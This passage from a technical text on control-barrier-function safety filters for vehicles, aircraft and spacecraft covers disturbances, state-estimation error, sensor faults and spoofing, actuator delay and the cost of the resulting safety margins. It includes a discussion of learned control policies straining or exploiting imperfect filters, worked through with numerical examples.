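$$\dot x = f(x) + g_1(x)u + g_2(x)w,$$

where $w$ is an unknown disturbance from a bounded set $W$, and require

$$L_f h + L_{g_1}h\,u + L_{g_2}h\,w + \alpha(h) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } w \in W.$$

If $W$ is a polytope (a region with flat sides and a finite number of corners), the filter needs to check only the corners.

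The original $h$ often fails this stricter test. If wind can push the braking vehicle towards the obstacle with an acceleration of up to 0.2, the condition at the edge of the old safe set requires a command of −1.2, which is more than the brakes can deliver. The designer has to switch to $h = -1.6p - v^2$, which gives the same safe set as the weak brakes did. At $p = -1$, $v = 1$, the filter now sends −0.7 instead of −0.5, even when there is no wind.

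A disturbance observer can reduce this cost. It compares the predicted motion with the measured motion and estimates the disturbance from the difference. The filter then only has to allow for the error in that estimate. If the observer finds that the wind contributes between 0.02 and 0.08, the filter reserves 0.08 instead of 0.2. Fikri (2026), in *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems*, combines such an observer with actuator limits. His filter also computes a feasibility reserve, a signed number that shows whether a permitted command exists and how much room remains. (For the braking vehicle, a comparable number is $h/2v$, the gap between the highest permitted command and full braking.)

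Fikri simulated all 16 extreme combinations of the uncertain model parameters. The filter stayed feasible and safe in each, but the smallest torque reserve was 0.007 newton metres, about 0.6% of the 1.18 available. The result also assumes a bound on how quickly the disturbance can change, which a sharp gust might exceed.

Abate and colleagues tested a robust switching filter on a spacecraft platform floating on an air bearing, while a person with a joystick tried to point the platform's laser into a ring. The filter kept the beam out of the ring. Its guarantee holds only for disturbance torques of up to 0.02 newton metres about each axis, which is 4% of the torque available about the two weaker axes. Allowing for larger disturbances would enlarge the boxes of predicted states, so the filter would have to take over earlier.

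### A wrong estimate of the state

A filter can have a perfect model and still approve the wrong command if it has the wrong state. With a position error of 1 metre, the braking vehicle's filter permits acceleration where it should require braking. Smaller errors matter too. Suppose the estimate is $p = -1$, $v = 1$, but the true position may be 10 centimetres closer and the true speed 0.05 metres per second higher. In the worst case,

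$$h = 2 \times 0.9 - 1.05^2 \approx 0.70,$$

and the safe limit on the command is −0.67, not −0.5.

Several recent filters subtract a term for this uncertainty from the barrier condition. With $\hat x$ for the estimated state,

$$L_f h(\hat x) + L_g h(\hat x)\,u + \alpha(h(\hat x)) - \rho \ge 0.$$

They differ in how they choose $\rho$. A *measurement-robust* barrier function bases it on a known bound on the estimation error. Part of $\rho$ grows with the size of the command, because the effect of a command can also be uncertain. On the braking vehicle, one unit of command changes $\dot h$ by $-2v$, so an error in speed has a larger effect during hard braking. Because that part of $\rho$ is not linear in the command, the filter has to solve a somewhat harder problem than a quadratic program.

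The error bound is often the hardest part to supply. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) considers vehicles that estimate their motion from a camera and inertial sensors. Their position error grows between satellite navigation updates, so a bound that is right just after an update may be wrong a minute later. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) introduces a robust barrier function that uses two fixed constants instead of requiring the size of the error beforehand.

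*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) compares these options and finds a weakness in each. Fixed constants can't adapt when the error grows, which may lead to violations. If the constants are tuned in flight, then once the error passes a certain level, the filter can only guarantee that the vehicle stays within a larger set than intended, so the vehicle may go somewhat beyond its limit. Checking the condition for every state the vehicle might be in is conservative, scales poorly, and can leave no action that satisfies it. For example, if an aircraft can't tell whether an obstacle is slightly to its left or right, no single turn is certain to increase the distance.

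Uncertainty about the state also makes infeasibility more likely. Suppose the estimate is $p = -0.6$, $v = 1$, where $h = 0.2$. With the same errors as before, the worst-case $h$ is about −0.10, and no deliverable command satisfies the condition. The vehicle is probably safe, but the filter can't certify any command. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) addresses both problems by simulating a backup manoeuvre from the estimated state with an allowance for the error. It proves that a permitted command within the actuator limits exists throughout the resulting, smaller set. Near the edge of that set, corrections from new measurements caused excessive chatter, which a further allowance for the corrections reduced.

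### Failed sensors and false signals

Error bounds apply only while a sensor works, because one that has failed, frozen or fallen behind can be wrong by any amount. If the braking vehicle coasts at 1 metre per second and the filter uses a position that is 0.3 seconds old, the vehicle is 30 centimetres closer than the filter calculates. At a true distance of 0.7 metres, the filter allows −0.5 when the limit should be −0.8. The filter can correct a known delay by predicting the motion since the measurement, provided the measurement has a reliable time stamp.

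Integrity monitors check for errors that a bound doesn't cover. The F-16's ground-collision system uses a set of hardware and software tests, called System Wide Integrity Management, to reduce the risk that a single failure disables the system or triggers a harmful manoeuvre. Comparing independent sensors helps more than checking one sensor against a plausible range, because a frozen position reading often stays within that range. The filter can detect a disagreement between two sensors, but it usually needs a third to tell which one is wrong.

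The filter also needs a rule for what happens after the monitor detects a failure. On a crewed F-16, the system can stop acting and leave the aircraft to the pilot. On an uncrewed vehicle, that would leave the policy in control without a filter when its own inputs may be wrong. A better fallback is a manoeuvre that doesn't use the failed sensor. The braking vehicle can brake without knowing its position, as long as it can tell when it has stopped. An aeroplane might hold level flight with its inertial sensors, but it could still hit a mountain ahead.

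Deliberate false signals are harder to detect than random faults because the sender can make them plausible. A false position can make the filter approve a dangerous command, and a false obstacle can trigger an unnecessary evasive manoeuvre. Authenticating signals and comparing them with sensors that don't depend on radio reduces the risk. A measurement-robust filter protects against the remaining false signals only if its error bound includes the largest false shift that these checks would miss. That bound may be much larger than the one for ordinary noise.

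### Delay, faults and limits below the filter

A correct command can take effect too late. If the vehicle is accelerating fully at speed $v$ when the filter commands full braking, a pure delay of $\tau$ seconds lengthens the stopping distance by $2v\tau + \tau^2$ metres, which is $\tau^2$ more than a gradual lag with time constant $\tau$ would add. At $\tau = 0.1$, the difference is only 1 centimetre.

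The remedy is to filter each command for the state in which it will take effect, which the computer can predict using the commands it has already sent. At $p = -1$, $v = 1$, with a full acceleration still in progress, the predicted state is $p = -0.895$, $v = 1.1$, and the limit becomes −0.74 instead of −0.5. Any error in the model will also affect the prediction, and if the delay varies, the filter must allow for the longest one.

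An actuator fault can end the guarantee even if every command is correct. For example, suppose a vehicle brakes with two thrusters, and one fails when the vehicle is 0.8 metres from an obstacle and approaching at 1 metre per second. It could have stopped in time with both thrusters, but with one it needs 1 metre. If the fault is detected, the filter can switch to the damaged vehicle's smaller safe set, but switching helps only if the vehicle is already inside that set.

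The vehicle is guaranteed to survive the fault only if it always stays in the smaller set, which limits its speed at a distance of 1 metre to 1 metre per second instead of 1.41. The inspection filters impose a similar restriction, since they keep the spacecraft in states from which it would not hit its target during 500 seconds without thrust.

The guarantee can also fail if the filter ignores how fast the actuators can move. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) studies a missile whose fins deflect up to 30 degrees either way at no more than 90 degrees per second. A full reversal takes at least two thirds of a second, so a filter that accounts only for the 30-degree limit could rely on a reversal that the fins can't make in time. One solution is to treat the actuator's position as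 part of the state and have the filter set how fast it changes. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* uses this approach for the vehicle's inputs and proves that any input outside its range returns to it.

Autenrieb and colleagues are mainly concerned with a subtler problem. A filter changes the feedback loop when it intervenes. With one actuator and one active constraint $au + b \ge 0$, the closed form for the executed command reduces to

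$$u_{safe} = -\frac{b}{a},$$

and the proposed command has dropped out. Whatever the original controller did to damp oscillations or tolerate delay no longer affects the vehicle. Engineers may have tuned that controller carefully and measured how much delay and model error the loop could withstand, but those measurements don't apply while the filter is active. If the controller contains an integrator, which accumulates past errors, it may also build up a large correction that takes effect when the filter lets go.

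Their remedy is to filter the *reference*, such as the requested angle of attack, and leave the controller below it unchanged. The filter predicts how the controller and the vehicle will respond together, so it needs an accurate model of both. In their simulation, this design kept the missile within its angle-of-attack limits during aggressive manoeuvres. It suits a policy that gives references to a conventional autopilot much better than a neural network that moves the fins directly, because with the network there is no simple model of the loop for the filter to use.

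### Does a learned policy strain a filter more than a pilot?

Near the edge of the safe set, even small errors can lead to a violation. Suppose the position error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. A vehicle whose estimated position is 5 centimetres inside the edge has about a 16% chance of actually being outside. At 15 centimetres, the chance is about 0.13%. A controller that keeps the vehicle at the edge is therefore far more likely to cause a violation than one that only occasionally brings it close.

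Optimisation can produce that behaviour because, when the reward increases towards a limit, the best path often runs along it. In the two-wall version of the braking vehicle, where the reward pulls the vehicle towards points beyond the walls, Zhang and colleagues report that the trained policy "rides the feasibility boundary". With an accurate filter, this gives the highest return without a violation, but it leaves little room for error. In the same experiments, cutting the maximum weight on safety in the filter's training to a quarter reduced the share of safe flights from 100% to 0.01%, while the return rose from −220.64 to −208.23. With the barrier function that ignores the acceleration limit, raising the gain from 0.5 to 3 reduced the share from 99.95% to zero.

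These failures are more systematic than chance, because if an error in the filter lets the policy earn more reward, training can teach the policy to exploit that error on every flight. An ordinary pilot has no such incentive. In the F-16 study behind the 1.5-second criterion, pilots who saw the ground coming pulled up well before the last possible moment.

A filter with a simplified model can withstand severe strain, including from a person. The F-16 filter of Singletary and colleagues held the geofence and altitude limits while a human pilot deliberately tried to break them. Learned policies can also need little intervention. In the docking ablation study, penalizing interventions nearly eliminated them, and the telescope-pointing policy of Yang and Ben-Larbi rarely entered the forbidden cone even without a filter.

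The tests used different vehicles, filters and tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable. The most likely interpretation is that the reward matters more than whether the controller is a person or a network. A policy rewarded for approaching a limit, and not penalized for relying on the filter, will probably strain the filter more than a normal pilot would. A policy penalized when the filter intervenes may strain it less.

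Rewarding a policy for larger values of $h$ may not keep it away from the edge of the safe set, because a larger $h$ doesn't necessarily mean a greater distance from the edge. Lin and colleagues show that, for any valid barrier function, a designer can construct another with the same safe set and almost arbitrary values at chosen states inside it. The reward could even be higher at states closer to the edge. It is better to reward a physical quantity, such as the spare stopping distance in metres.

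### What margins cost

Nearly every remedy for these errors shrinks the set of states in which the policy may operate. For the braking vehicle, this restriction is easy to express as a speed limit. In the table, each error has its worst value, and in the rows with a delay, the vehicle is still accelerating fully when the filter commands full braking.

| Allowance | Highest safe speed at 1 m | Highest safe speed at 10 m |
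|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 m/s | 4.47 m/s |
| Position error of 10 cm | 1.34 m/s | 4.45 m/s |
| Speed error of 0.05 m/s | 1.36 m/s | 4.42 m/s |
| Delay of 0.1 s | 1.22 m/s | 4.27 m/s |
| Brakes 20% weaker | 1.26 m/s | 4.00 m/s |
| All four together | 0.98 m/s | 3.75 m/s |
| Half the braking force lost | 1.00 m/s | 3.16 m/s |

Together, the first four allowances reduce the permitted speed by 31% at 1 metre from the obstacle but by only 16% at 10 metres. Position error hardly matters far from the obstacle, whereas weak brakes reduce the permitted speed by the same proportion at every distance. Better sensors and shorter delays may therefore help a docking vehicle more than a better thruster model would, though the opposite may be true for a vehicle that flies fast in open space.

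The row with all four errors is also pessimistic, because they rarely reach their worst values together. A designer can model the errors statistically and accept a small probability of violation, which recovers some of the speed. The guarantee then becomes probabilistic and depends on the assumed error distributions, including their rare extremes.

The right safety margin depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Hobbs and colleagues compare aircraft with lift doors. A door that reopens without reason delays people by a few seconds, so designers accept many false alarms to avoid missing a person. A false alarm from the F-16's ground-collision system is far more disruptive, which favours smaller margins.

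Better information can reduce a margin without increasing the risk. Disturbance observers reduce margins this way, and so does the learned filter of Eisele and colleagues, which becomes less restrictive as its model improves. For the braking vehicle, a brake test before each flight might let the filter allow for a 5% loss of braking force instead of 20%. If the margin covered only this loss, the highest safe speed at 10 metres would rise from 4.00 to 4.36 metres per second.
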